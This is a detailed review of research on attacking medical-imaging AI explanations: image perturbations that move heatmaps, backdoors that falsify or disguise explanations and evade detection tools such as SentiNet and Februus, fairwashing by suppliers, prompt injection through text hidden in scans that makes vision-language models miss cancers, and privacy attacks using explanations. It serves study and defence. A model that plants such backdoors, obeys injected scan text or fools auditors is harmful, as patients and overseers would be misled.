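The PSC is a correlation, so it ignores scale. If every map changed by a thousandth as much as its prediction, the PSC would be 1, although nobody could see the maps change. It is also hard to interpret when one of the two quantities hardly varies. The attack in the corner test kept the predictions almost constant by design, so the PSC was likely to be near zero whatever happened to the maps. The AUC and SSIM figures are stronger evidence.

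### The commercial prototype

Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor, without access to its design or weights. They calculated alterations that worked against three networks of their own, then gave the altered radiographs to the prototype. Such an attack works to the extent that different networks share weaknesses. Across four findings, the prototype's average AUC fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its new and original heatmaps stayed above 0.88.

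This fall is statistically significant but far smaller than the collapse in the researchers' own networks. The stability of the maps is also weaker evidence against them than it looks, because a modest fall in AUC is compatible with most predictions having barely changed, in which case a good heatmap should barely change either. Zhang and colleagues show four radiographs on which the prototype's probabilities changed greatly while the maps hardly changed, but the averages do not show how common such cases were. The prototype results cover only explanation-preserving attacks, so they do not show that an outsider could move the prototype's heatmap to a chosen location.

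### Whether radiologists notice the alteration

Two radiologists who co-wrote the paper trained on 150 pairs of radiographs with the answers marked, then tried to pick the altered image in each of 270 other pairs. The order within each pair was random. The radiologist with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right on 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years of experience was right on 63 (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that even experts find the alterations difficult to spot.

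Both readers scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which would be 135 correct pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. The experienced reader's 121 is 1.7 standard deviations below that average, which is compatible with guessing. The other reader's 63 is almost nine standard deviations below it, too far to be compatible with guessing.

If each reader had to choose one image from every pair, the reader who scored 23.3% picked the original more than three-quarters of the time. Someone who saw no difference would not do that, so this reader must have noticed a difference between the images and associated it with the wrong one. That would be odd after 150 marked examples.

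Other explanations are possible. The reader may have left some pairs unanswered, and the researchers may have counted those as errors, although the paper describes no "cannot tell" option. A mistake in the answer key could also have produced the result. The pairs may not have been independent, because the same radiograph could have appeared several times with alterations aimed at different saliency methods. But 23.3% would be within two standard deviations of 50% only if the 270 pairs were equivalent to about 14 independent ones.

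The scores do not support the paper's further suggestion that clinical experience may help radiologists spot alterations, since the experienced reader did no better than chance. Neither reader could reliably identify the altered image, even with the original beside it, and a clinician at work would have no original for comparison. However, the readers did not judge the heatmaps, and a bright square in the corner of a chest radiograph would probably look wrong to any radiologist.

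Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a more visible kind of alteration. They used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms with cancer. Their diagnostic network had correctly classified 363 of the original test images, and it gave the opposite answer on 251 of the altered versions (69.1%). The answer changed for 95.5% of the images with cancer removed and 65.5% of those with cancer inserted.

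Five breast imaging specialists then judged 436 images one at a time as real, not real or unsure. Half were altered, and each specialist caught between 29% and 71% of those. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The specialist who caught 71% of the altered images also recognised 94% of the real ones, but another caught 44% and recognised only 61% of the real ones, which is not far from guessing. Experience did not predict success, since the specialist with 14 years caught the fewest altered images and the one with seven years caught the most.

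The readers next studied 100 examples, each with the real image, the altered image and the difference between them. On a new set of images, one reader caught 65% of the alterations, up from 51%, and another caught 51%, up from 35%. Two stayed about the same, and the least experienced caught 27%, down from 44%. The reader who reached 65% became more suspicious in general and recognised only 49% of the real images, down from 65%.

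Zhou and colleagues did not test explanations, but forgeries like theirs would affect them. If someone inserts a tumour into a mammogram and a network classifies the image as cancerous, the classification is correct for the altered image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the false tumour and make the forgery more convincing.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that experts may easily catch attacks with imperceptible noise, because the network's wrong answer would not match what they see in the image. That mismatch would help against an explanation-preserving attack, in which the finding is wrong. In a prediction-preserving attack, the finding still matches the image and only the heatmap is wrong.

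### Other networks and explanation methods

The attack on radiographs used convolutional networks, as many medical systems do. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, a study by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues led from the University of Genoa, also tested transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how the patches relate to one another. The study covered four networks of each type and ten explanation methods, using skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. Its attack kept the prediction the same but lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally mattered most. The attack takes so much computing that the researchers ran it on only 100 images for each explanation method. It changed no pixel by more than 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

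The methods differed widely. On the chest X-rays, the average SSIM between the maps before and after the attack was:

| Explanation method | Type of network | SSIM across four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Convolutional | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | Convolutional | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| DeepLIFT (compares the image with a baseline) | Convolutional | 0.39 to 0.54 |
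| SmoothGrad | Convolutional | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| LibraGrad (a gradient method for transformers) | Transformer | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| AttnLRP (layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers) | Transformer | 0.53 to 0.92 |

SmoothGrad and AttnLRP were also the most stable on the other two datasets. On the retinal scans, AttnLRP's maps hardly changed, with an SSIM of at least 0.96.

The ranking depends partly on the measure. Repetto and colleagues also scored spatial agreement by blurring the maps slightly before comparing them, so that small shifts counted for less. With one network (ResNet-50) on the chest X-rays, the input gradient scored 0.76 for agreement and SmoothGrad 0.75, although their SSIM scores were 0.31 and 0.64. The gradient maps had evidently changed pixel by pixel but still covered much the same regions. Since a radiologist looks at regions, spatial agreement may be the more relevant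 measure. But two maps with faint scores spread over the whole image would also agree well, so neither measure is enough to tell whether a radiologist would look in a different place.

SmoothGrad's stability did not carry over to the corner test on CheXpert, where its maps reached an SSIM of 0.82 with the target on one network and 0.88 on the other. Zhang and colleagues steered the map towards a chosen pattern, whereas Repetto and colleagues only pushed it away from its original peaks. The two teams may also have allowed different amounts of pixel change. An explanation method that resists one attack may therefore fail against another.

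### Attackers without the network's weights

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had access to the network itself. An outsider might have only the prediction and heatmap that the software returns. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) showed that these can be enough to manipulate the heatmap. Its method, AttaXAI, searches by trial and error for an altered image whose heatmap copies a target map. The researchers tested it on 100 pairs of everyday images for each combination of network and dataset. The predicted class never changed, and the heatmaps came to resemble their targets under five explanation methods.

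The attack allowed up to 50,000 queries for each image, though many runs stopped improving after about 25,000. At one query a second, 50,000 would take almost 14 hours. The software would also have to return the full set of class probabilities and the heatmap every time. A hospital product that shows a clinician one finding and a coloured picture provides much less information, although Vitrack Tamam and colleagues consider the access their attack requires realistic. They also note that a heatmap numerically closer to the target did not always look more convincing.

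Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, avoided the long search. Their attack, eXIAA, also uses only predictions and explanations, but it makes a single alteration that blends in faint traces of another image. They tested it on ImageNet photographs with two networks and three explanation methods, and compared it with random noise. The comparison shows that much of the effect on one of the networks did not depend on the attack's design. For one explanation method, DeepLIFT SHAP, the results at two strengths were:

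| Network | Strength | Change in the map from eXIAA | Change in the map from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | Lightest | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | Moderate | 49.0% | 41.9% |
| ViT-B16 (transformer) | Lightest | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| ViT-B16 (transformer) | Moderate | 88.6% | 41.1% |

On the convolutional network, the lightest attack changed the map less than noise did, which is mainly evidence that the explanation is unstable. On the transformer, the attack changed the map more than twice as much as noise did, which is better evidence for the method. Pesce and colleagues did not steer the heatmap to a chosen place, and they judged visibility by SSIM without asking any viewers. By that measure, random noise altered the images less than the attack did.

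*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) extended explanation attacks to CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP's heatmap shows how closely each patch of the image matches the text. The attack, X-Shift, is designed to move the heatmap's highlighted area to an irrelevant part of the image without changing CLIP's answer. The paper's opening example is a radiologist reading a chest X-ray for pneumonia, but the experiments used only everyday photographs.

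The effect varied between the three collections of photographs. Babadi and Karimipour report the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack as intersection over union, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of $u$ means that a share $2u/(1+u)$ of the patches stayed in the top group. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, so roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed, and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, where roughly 84% to 93% stayed. In many of the Flickr30k pictures, a viewer would probably still look in much the same place.

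Babadi and Karimipour also write in their introduction that X-Shift needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture, but the method uses gradients, which an attacker ordinarily calculates from the model itself. This is no obstacle with CLIP, which anyone can download, but a hospital's private model would be harder to attack. A further test raises doubts about how the attack works. Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the objective that targets the heatmap and report that the heatmap then barely shifted. By their own overlap measure, however, it shifted more than under the full attack (the overlap was 0.72 without that part and 0.79 with it, where lower means a larger shift).

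### Text hidden in a scan

A vision-language model that writes a description of a scan can also read any words that appear in it. Someone who can add text to the image can therefore give the model instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy images and tissue slides. The added instructions, some in the image and some in the accompanying text, aimed to make the model overlook the cancer. Over 594 attacks, all four models missed many more lesions:

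| Model | Lesions missed without the attack | Lesions missed with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or faint lettering, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models. All four are general-purpose models from 2024 and missed many cancers even without an attack, so these rates do not necessarily apply to newer models or to medical products. Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment did not test whether hidden text could make a model report a cancer that was not there.

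In a later study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in both directions and also examined written reasoning. They gave four models 100 clips covering eight tasks, such as detecting polyps or a needle. When misleading text was visible throughout the clip, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's fell from 70% to 16%. In a smaller test, false text made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding where there was none.

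For ten clips with visible bleeding, the researchers asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Without an attack, both Gemini models were right at every step. With misleading text in the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 73% to 90% on the steps and 77% on the verdict. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell to 37% on flow and 33% on quantity. A surgeon who read the reasoning to check the verdict would often have found false observations that supported it.

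Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the hidden text disrupts how the model perceives the video rather than just overriding its final answer. This conclusion assumes that the written steps accurately record how the model reached its answer. The model could instead have produced the false answer first and then written observations to fit it, and the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. Asking for reasoning did not consistently protect the models. Under attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy on these clips from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini's from 50% to 37%.

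### Access to images in a working hospital

The experiments on heatmaps gave the attacker very different levels of access:

| Experiment | What the attacker had | Medical images | What happened to the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | The network | No | It moved, in some tests towards a chosen region |
| Zhang and colleagues, own networks | The network | Yes | It moved to a chosen corner, or stayed similar while the finding changed |
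| Zhang and colleagues, prototype | Substitute networks | Yes | It stayed similar while the AUC fell |
| Repetto and colleagues | The network | Yes | It moved away from its original peaks |
| Vitrack Tamam and colleagues | Predictions and heatmaps, up to 50,000 queries | No | It copied a chosen map |
| Pesce and colleagues | Predictions and heatmaps | No | It changed, with no chosen target |
| Babadi and Karimipour | The model's gradients | No | It shifted partly towards irrelevant areas |

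None of these experiments moved the heatmap on a medical scan without access to the network. The prototype experiment comes closest, but it aimed to change the finding. Query-based attacks would probably work on radiographs too, since their design does not depend on the subject of the picture, but it is not known how many queries they would need or how visible the changes would be.

The researchers also passed the altered files directly to the network. Hospital software may resize, compress or adjust a scan first, which could weaken an alteration of only one or two brightness steps. Repetto and colleagues tested compression and attacks separately, so they did not test whether an attack survives compression. Networks trained to resist small changes might also be harder to attack (see the section on defences).

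None of these experiments measured what a clinician decided after seeing an altered heatmap. The readers in the radiograph and mammogram studies judged only whether an image was genuine. A heatmap that moved from one part of the lung to another would be a more serious test than a square in the corner, because it could look medically reasonable.

Above all, every experiment assumed that the attacker already had access to the image. In a hospital, the attacker would have to reach the scan after the scanner produced it and before the AI software read it. Clusmann and colleagues point out that some images come from outside providers on discs or through servers with varying protection, and that hospitals may send images to an external company for analysis. An attacker could plausibly gain access at any of these points, but the study did not test them. Researchers have tampered with scans in a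 hospital, as a later section describes, but their demonstration does not show how often an attacker could gain such access. An attacker who did could also mislead people without using the heatmap, by adding a tumour to the scan or removing one.

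## Experiments that alter the model or the software around it

Altering a model once can affect the explanation of every scan it reads afterwards, whereas an attacker who alters scans has to repeat the work for each patient. The attacker may be the model's supplier, who needs no access to the hospital. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a hypothetical developer who discovers that a model relies on race and, instead of correcting it, alters it so that its explanations no longer show race as important. A regulator who receives only the altered model cannot compare it with the original.

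Outsiders could also attack by breaking into a running system and replacing the whole model, as Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) point out in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*.

### What an acceptance test would miss

As described earlier, an altered model can pass an acceptance test by being nearly as accurate as the original or by agreeing with it on nearly every input. Noppel and Wressnegger define agreement by comparing the two models' answers directly. If $F$ is the original model, $\tilde F$ the altered one and $P$ a collection of scans, the models agree to within a small margin $\epsilon$ when

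$$1-\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[F(x)=\tilde F(x)\big]\le\epsilon.$$

If two models are each right on 90% of scans but make their mistakes on different ones, they have the same accuracy but disagree on 20% of scans. Two models that agree on 99% of scans can differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point. A hospital updating a product could check how often the new version agrees with the old one, but a first-time buyer can usually check only accuracy.

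Neither condition involves the explanation. Both cover only the scans in the test, so a model can meet both and still behave in many different ways on inputs that don't resemble real data.

### Falsifying every heatmap

Heo and colleagues were the first to show that someone can falsify a network's heatmaps by altering the network without changing the images. They altered VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. They designed some of the altered networks to give uninformative maps, such as ones that highlighted the edge of the picture. They designed others to swap the maps for two objects, so that the map for "elephant" would highlight a fire engine in the same picture.

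The uninformative maps were easy to produce. On 10,000 photographs that the researchers had not used to alter the networks, the attacks on Grad-CAM succeeded 82% to 97% of the time when the aim was to highlight the edge, and 96% to almost 100% of the time when the aim was to suppress the areas that had originally mattered most. These attacks reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. The researchers put the loss at around 2% overall, although the largest drop was 3.1 points, in an attack on a different explanation method.

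This kind of success rate depends on how different a map must be to count as falsified, and the researchers set that threshold. Noppel and colleagues considered such thresholds subjective and reported the distance between maps instead.

Swapping the heatmaps of two objects was harder. With Grad-CAM, the swap worked in 76% to 88% of test pictures on ResNet50. On VGG19 it worked for 70% of the fire engine maps but only 1% of the elephant maps, and on DenseNet121 it almost never worked. A supplier may therefore find it much easier to make a heatmap meaningless than to make it support a particular false explanation.

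Heo and colleagues tested whether altering one DenseNet121 had changed what it relied on, in which case its new maps could have been faithful. They disrupted parts of each picture, starting with those that a map ranked as most important. When they followed the original network's maps, the predictions of the original and altered networks weakened at almost the same rate. When they followed the falsified maps, the predictions weakened less than when they disrupted parts at random. The altered network evidently still relied on much the same parts of the picture as the original, although its own maps highlighted other parts.

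### Heatmaps that go wrong only when a trigger appears

If a network's explanation maps are always wrong, users may notice after looking at a few. A backdoor helps the attacker avoid this because the maps stay correct until a chosen pattern appears in the image. Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, tested such backdoors in a setting where a user downloads a model published by the attacker. They describe their attack as the first of its kind, though Baniecki and Biecek also list work in which Viering and colleagues put a backdoor in a network's Grad-CAM explanations.

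In their medical test, Fang and Choromanska used a DenseNet121 network to detect 14 chest diseases in a public collection of radiographs. The trigger was a moiré pattern, the wavy stripes that often appear when someone photographs a screen. In their example, the altered network's maps for the clean radiograph highlighted the abnormality that an expert had boxed. Adding the stripes left the finding unchanged, but the maps then highlighted an irrelevant area.

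The researchers altered the network separately for three explanation methods, one of which, VisualBackProp, does not use gradients. For each method, they tried to move the map to the edge of the image and, in a separate version, only to move it away from the areas that had originally scored highest. The unaltered network had an AUC of 0.837 on clean radiographs.

| Explanation method | Aim | Maps still correct on clean radiographs | Maps falsified when the trigger was present | AUC on clean radiographs |
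|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Move to the edge | 99.9% | 83.7% | 0.837 |
| Grad-CAM | Move away from the original areas | 91.3% | 88.0% | 0.828 |
| Input gradient | Move to the edge | 99.0% | 75.0% | 0.822 |
| Input gradient | Move away from the original areas | 94.0% | 63.1% | 0.831 |
| VisualBackProp | Move to the edge | 100% | 94.0% | 0.836 |
| VisualBackProp | Move away from the original areas | 100% | 99.2% | 0.836 |

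The alterations lowered AUC on clean radiographs by at most 0.015, from 0.837 to 0.822. The stripes alone lowered the unaltered network's AUC by more, to 0.818. A buyer who saw an AUC of 0.822 would have little reason to suspect tampering. The loss was larger in a second test, on photographs of 200 bird species, where one altered VGG19 network lost 7.3 percentage points of accuracy.

The success rates do not measure whether a clinician would be misled, because the researchers did not ask clinicians to judge any of the maps. A radiologist would probably distrust a map that highlighted only the edge of a radiograph, but a map that had merely moved away from the disease could look more believable. The trigger is unlikely to appear in files that come straight from a scanner. It would matter more where staff photograph a screen to share a scan, because it could then appear without any action by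 the attacker.

Fang and Choromanska conclude that none of the existing defences they tested was effective, but their results for one defence, smoothing the image to remove noise, were mixed. For Grad-CAM, smoothing reduced the share of maps that moved to the edge from 83.7% to 17.5%, while the AUC on clean radiographs fell from 0.837 to 0.819. Smoothing was much less effective against the other Grad-CAM attack, which still succeeded on 53.8% of radiographs.

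They also reversed the arrangement, so that the network gave correct maps only when the trigger was present. They proposed this as a security feature, with the trigger as a key for authorised users. A dishonest supplier could use it to keep the correct maps for itself and give customers false ones.

### Hiding a changed finding

Fang and Choromanska's backdoors did not change the model's prediction. Noppel and colleagues built backdoors that do, and tested two ways of using the explanation to hide the change. In a "red herring", a dual attack, the explanation draws attention to an irrelevant part of the image. In a "full disguise", an explanation-preserving attack, the explanation map matches the one the original network would have given for the image without the trigger.

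The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs 32 pixels wide, and a network that was 91.9% accurate. The trigger was a small square in the picture. In the full disguise, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.8% of the pictures with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 90.9% and 91.9%. When the researchers trained the network to maximise structural similarity (SSIM), the average SSIM between the disguised and original maps was 0.84 for Grad-CAM and 0.61 for the input gradient. The input-gradient maps changed noticeably by this measure, although the researchers judged that they still looked very similar.

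This attack also defeats security tools that rely on explanations. An ordinary backdoor can usually be detected because the network relies on the trigger, so a faithful heatmap highlights it. SentiNet, one such tool, cuts out the highlighted area and pastes it onto clean images to see whether it changes their labels too. A classifier using SentiNet's measurements could tell images with an ordinary trigger from clean ones with at least 99% accuracy. Against the disguised backdoor, its accuracy was at most 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

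A second tool, Februus, removes the highlighted area and fills the gap with realistic content. It reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoor still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time because Februus removed the wrong part of the picture.

A backdoor built for one explanation method often failed to fool another, so comparing several methods may help reveal an attack. Noppel and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare for several methods at once, but they argue that the attacker cannot know which one an analyst will use and that preparing for all of them would probably take too much computing. This offers little protection when the attacker is the supplier, because a company that sells the network together with its heatmap software knows which method the customer will see.

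*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the work, includes a test on software that detects malicious Android apps. When the trigger was present, the altered network classified every malicious app as harmless, and the ten features presented as most important were almost always the harmless ones the researchers had chosen. On apps without the trigger, the network's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, hardly changed, going from 0.679 to 0.672. A buyer who checked only that score would have missed that the share of correct warnings fell from 66% to 57% and the share of malicious apps caught rose from 70% to 81%.

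These attacks assume control over the training process. Someone who contributes scans to a shared training collection has much less power, and Noppel and Wressnegger considered it an open question whether poisoned training data could help much in falsifying explanations. Noppel's 2026 thesis describes a composite attack in which poisoned data plant a backdoor that changes the prediction, and a separate perturbation of each image falsifies the explanation. The attacker doesn't need to control the training but does need access to each scan.

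Noppel and colleagues did not test their disguised backdoors on medical images. Both parts of the attack exist separately in radiology, since backdoors can change the findings of medical networks, and Fang and Choromanska's backdoor moved a medical network's heatmaps. It is therefore plausible that the combination would work on radiographs, but the success rates for tiny photographs do not show how well.

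### Fairwashing and what an auditor can conclude

A supplier can also leave the network unchanged and alter the software around it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues formally defined fairwashing in 2019. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes it as constructing a proxy model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. This is a system manipulation in Noppel and Wressnegger's classification, so tests of the network's accuracy or agreement cannot detect it.

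For example, an imaging company might describe its network with a few simple rules about the size and density of a shadow. Even if the rules reproduce 95% of the network's findings, the other 5% could include every patient whose finding depended on something the company would prefer to hide, such as which hospital took the scan.

In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a supplier can also deceive LIME and SHAP. Both methods are vulnerable because they rely on a model's outputs for altered inputs. For example, LIME hides patches of a chest radiograph and runs the network on the resulting images, which have blank areas that no scanner would produce. A network can behave differently on these images than on real scans, so the explanation may correctly describe how it treats the altered images but not how it reaches its findings on patients' real scans.

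Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, found another way to mislead LIME. Their attack, Makrut, exploits the difference between a model's probabilities and its final label. A change in the probabilities could greatly alter an explanation calculated from them while leaving the label the same, and a test that records only labels would miss it. The attack could make a model's explanations uninformative, hide the features behind an unfair decision, or produce an explanation chosen by the attacker when a trigger was present. Hegde and colleagues warn that these explanations remain unreliable even when the user can verify that the answers came from the right model.

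An auditor who sees a reassuring explanation should therefore conclude only that the model behaved acceptably on the inputs that the explanation method tried. An explanation that shows a model relying on race deserves more attention, because the supplier would have little reason to forge it, although a saboteur might. In either case, the auditor would learn more from the model's findings on real scans, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of patients, although this would not necessarily show the cause of any differences.

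It's also difficult to detect a supplier's manipulation by asking for more explanations. Baniecki and Biecek describe experiments in which users who could only query a company's system would have needed impractically many queries to detect it. An auditor who can inspect the model itself has a better chance, as the section on checks explains.

### When explanations revealed the backdoor

There is also evidence that explanations can expose tampering in medical models. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, planted ordinary backdoors in networks that classify skin lesions or brain MRI slices. They then examined the networks with three methods: a plain saliency map (the input gradient), the gradient multiplied by the image, and Guided Grad-CAM. The results depended on the trigger:

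| Trigger | Images | Success of the backdoor | What the explanations revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen marks on the skin | Skin lesions | 96% | All three methods highlighted the marks |
| A very slightly brighter black background | Brain MRI | 100% | Only the plain saliency map exposed the background |
| A slight distortion of the whole image | Brain MRI | 96% | The rankings of important pixels were unstable |

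The pen marks were the easiest case because they are visible, cover a limited area, and lie outside the lesion. A dermatologist who saw them highlighted would know that something was wrong. The maps did not highlight the lesion itself.

The background trigger was too faint for a person to notice. Multiplying the gradient by the image probably failed to highlight it because this method, like integrated gradients with a black baseline, gives dark pixels almost no attribution. The plain saliency map partly highlighted the background even on a scan with a real tumour and no trigger. This may be the most useful result for a hospital, which would not normally have an example of the trigger, but the researchers show it on only one scan.

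The distortion was harder to find because it affected the same tissue the network needed for its diagnosis, so no highlighted area could separate the distortion from that tissue.

Nikulins and colleagues conclude that explanations detected the background trigger better than the other two triggers. Their heatmaps do not support this for the pen marks, which all three methods revealed. The researchers also checked each method by removing pixels in order of importance and recording the change in the prediction, using 25 images for each trigger. For the skin images, they replaced the removed pixels with white, but the network classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence. The removal test is therefore a poor check on the pen-mark results, and the heatmaps are better evidence.

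The backdoors in this study were designed only to change the finding, not to hide the trigger from the explanation. That matters because in Noppel and colleagues' experiments with SentiNet and Februus, heatmaps exposed the ordinary backdoor but missed the disguised one, although the trigger was just as visible in the picture. A hospital can therefore treat a highlighted pen mark or blank background as a reason to investigate, but a normal-looking heatmap does not prove that a model is free of backdoors.

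### Training on expert-drawn regions

Developers sometimes alter a model's explanations with good intentions. If a network relies on a scanner's marker, they may ask radiologists to outline the diseased areas and then train the network to produce heatmaps that match the outlines. The developers hope the network will learn to rely on signs of disease instead of the marker.

Noppel and Wressnegger warn that this closely resembles the attacks that falsify explanations. In both cases, training rewards a network for accurate predictions and for maps that match a chosen target. They ask, but do not test, whether the network really stops using the misleading feature or whether the developers have accidentally forged the explanation.

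The network that Heo and colleagues altered still relied on much the same parts of each picture after its maps had changed, which shows that training can correct or corrupt a map without a matching change in the prediction. However, they had trained the network to give misleading maps, so the result does not show how often well-meant training has the same effect. Training might more easily lead a network to use the diseased area than to highlight it falsely, especially if the training images include enough cases without the marker.

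A better-looking heatmap cannot show that the network has stopped relying on the marker, because the training rewarded the network for producing such a heatmap. Developers would have to test the network on scans where the marker and the disease do not occur together, or remove the marker and see whether the finding changes. If the network still reports pneumonia in healthy patients whenever the marker is present, the training has improved only the heatmap.

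## Experiments that extract private data from explanations

Even an attacker who alters nothing may be able to extract private data from explanations. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, compared 25 studies of such attacks. Researchers attempted model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour by querying it, in 13 of them. Nine studies covered membership inference, or working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Four covered model inversion, which reconstructs a private input or part of it. (One study covered both extraction and membership inference.)

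None of the attacks in the comparison used medical scans. The closest data were EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity and tables of health records, and the image experiments mostly used digits, faces and everyday objects. The results show how explanations can leak private data, but they don't measure the leakage from a radiology product.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Models can leak private data through their predictions alone, so a successful attack does not prove that the explanations were to blame. Oksuz and colleagues define the added leakage as

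$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

Here $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the prediction, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. If an attacker identifies 70% of records correctly with heatmaps and 68% without them, the heatmaps add two percentage points. Many studies introduce explanations and a better attack method at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

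The risk also depends on how the attacker gets the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways, which might look like this in imaging:

| Source of the explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The system returns it | A customer submits a scan and receives a heatmap |
| The attacker derives it | The attacker trains a substitute model on the system's answers and calculates heatmaps from the substitute |
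| Another person's explanation leaks | A thief copies a patient's stored report, including the heatmap |
| Privileged access | An employee of the vendor uses information from training or debugging |
| Publication | The vendor releases a simplified model that describes the original |

A vendor that switches off its heatmaps stops the first kind of attack but not the second. Limiting the number of queries does not protect a patient whose report has already leaked.

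### Copying the model

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows why gradients are useful for copying a model. For a linear model $f(x)=w^Tx$, the gradient is $w$ itself, so a single gradient explanation reveals every weight.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, crossing an edge between two flat pieces of the surface changes the gradient by the contribution of one hidden unit. The difference between the gradients on either side therefore reveals that unit's weights, apart from their sign. Milli and colleagues proved that if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, an attacker can recover such a network with a number of gradient queries that grows roughly as $h\log h$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of pixels. An attacker who sees only the output needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries for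 an image of $d$ pixels, because each query returns one number instead of $d$.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, a copied network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Each digit has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, which is more data than the 1,000 labels. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, Oksuz and colleagues report that gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold, at a lower target accuracy. The theorem does not cover these deeper networks.

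A heatmap on a hospital screen reveals much less than a raw gradient. It usually doesn't show whether each value is positive or negative, it rounds the values to a colour scale, and a Grad-CAM map may contain only 49 numbers. Oksuz and colleagues found in an earlier attack that LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels were not informative enough to copy an image classifier. The risk is probably greatest where a vendor's software interface returns the underlying numbers.

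Counterfactual explanations also help attackers by showing where the model's decision changes. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, a copy of a model made with 1,000 queries agreed with the original on about 93% of decisions on census records. However, none of the FDA-cleared imaging products that McNamara and colleagues examined offered counterfactuals.

Extraction mainly threatens the vendor's trade secrets, but it can also endanger patients. An outsider with a good copy of the model would have the gradients that most attacks on heatmaps need, and could also use the copy to practice membership inference or inversion.

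### Finding out whose records trained the model

Membership in a model's training data can by itself reveal a patient's diagnosis. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the best treatment for a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record helped to train it can conclude that the patient has the disease. The attacker must already have the record, so in imaging this threat comes from someone who has a person's scan but does not know the diagnosis.

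Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether the spread of values in an explanation reveals membership. For an explanation $\phi$ with $n$ values and mean $\mu$, their attack classifies a record as a member if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\mu)^2 \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the training records. Near those records the prediction is stable, so the gradients are small and vary little. New records more often lie close to the boundary, where gradients are larger.

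The results of the gradient attack varied greatly between datasets:

| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Succeeded |
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Succeeded |
| Hospital patients with diabetes | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |
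| Everyday images, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Everyday images, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |

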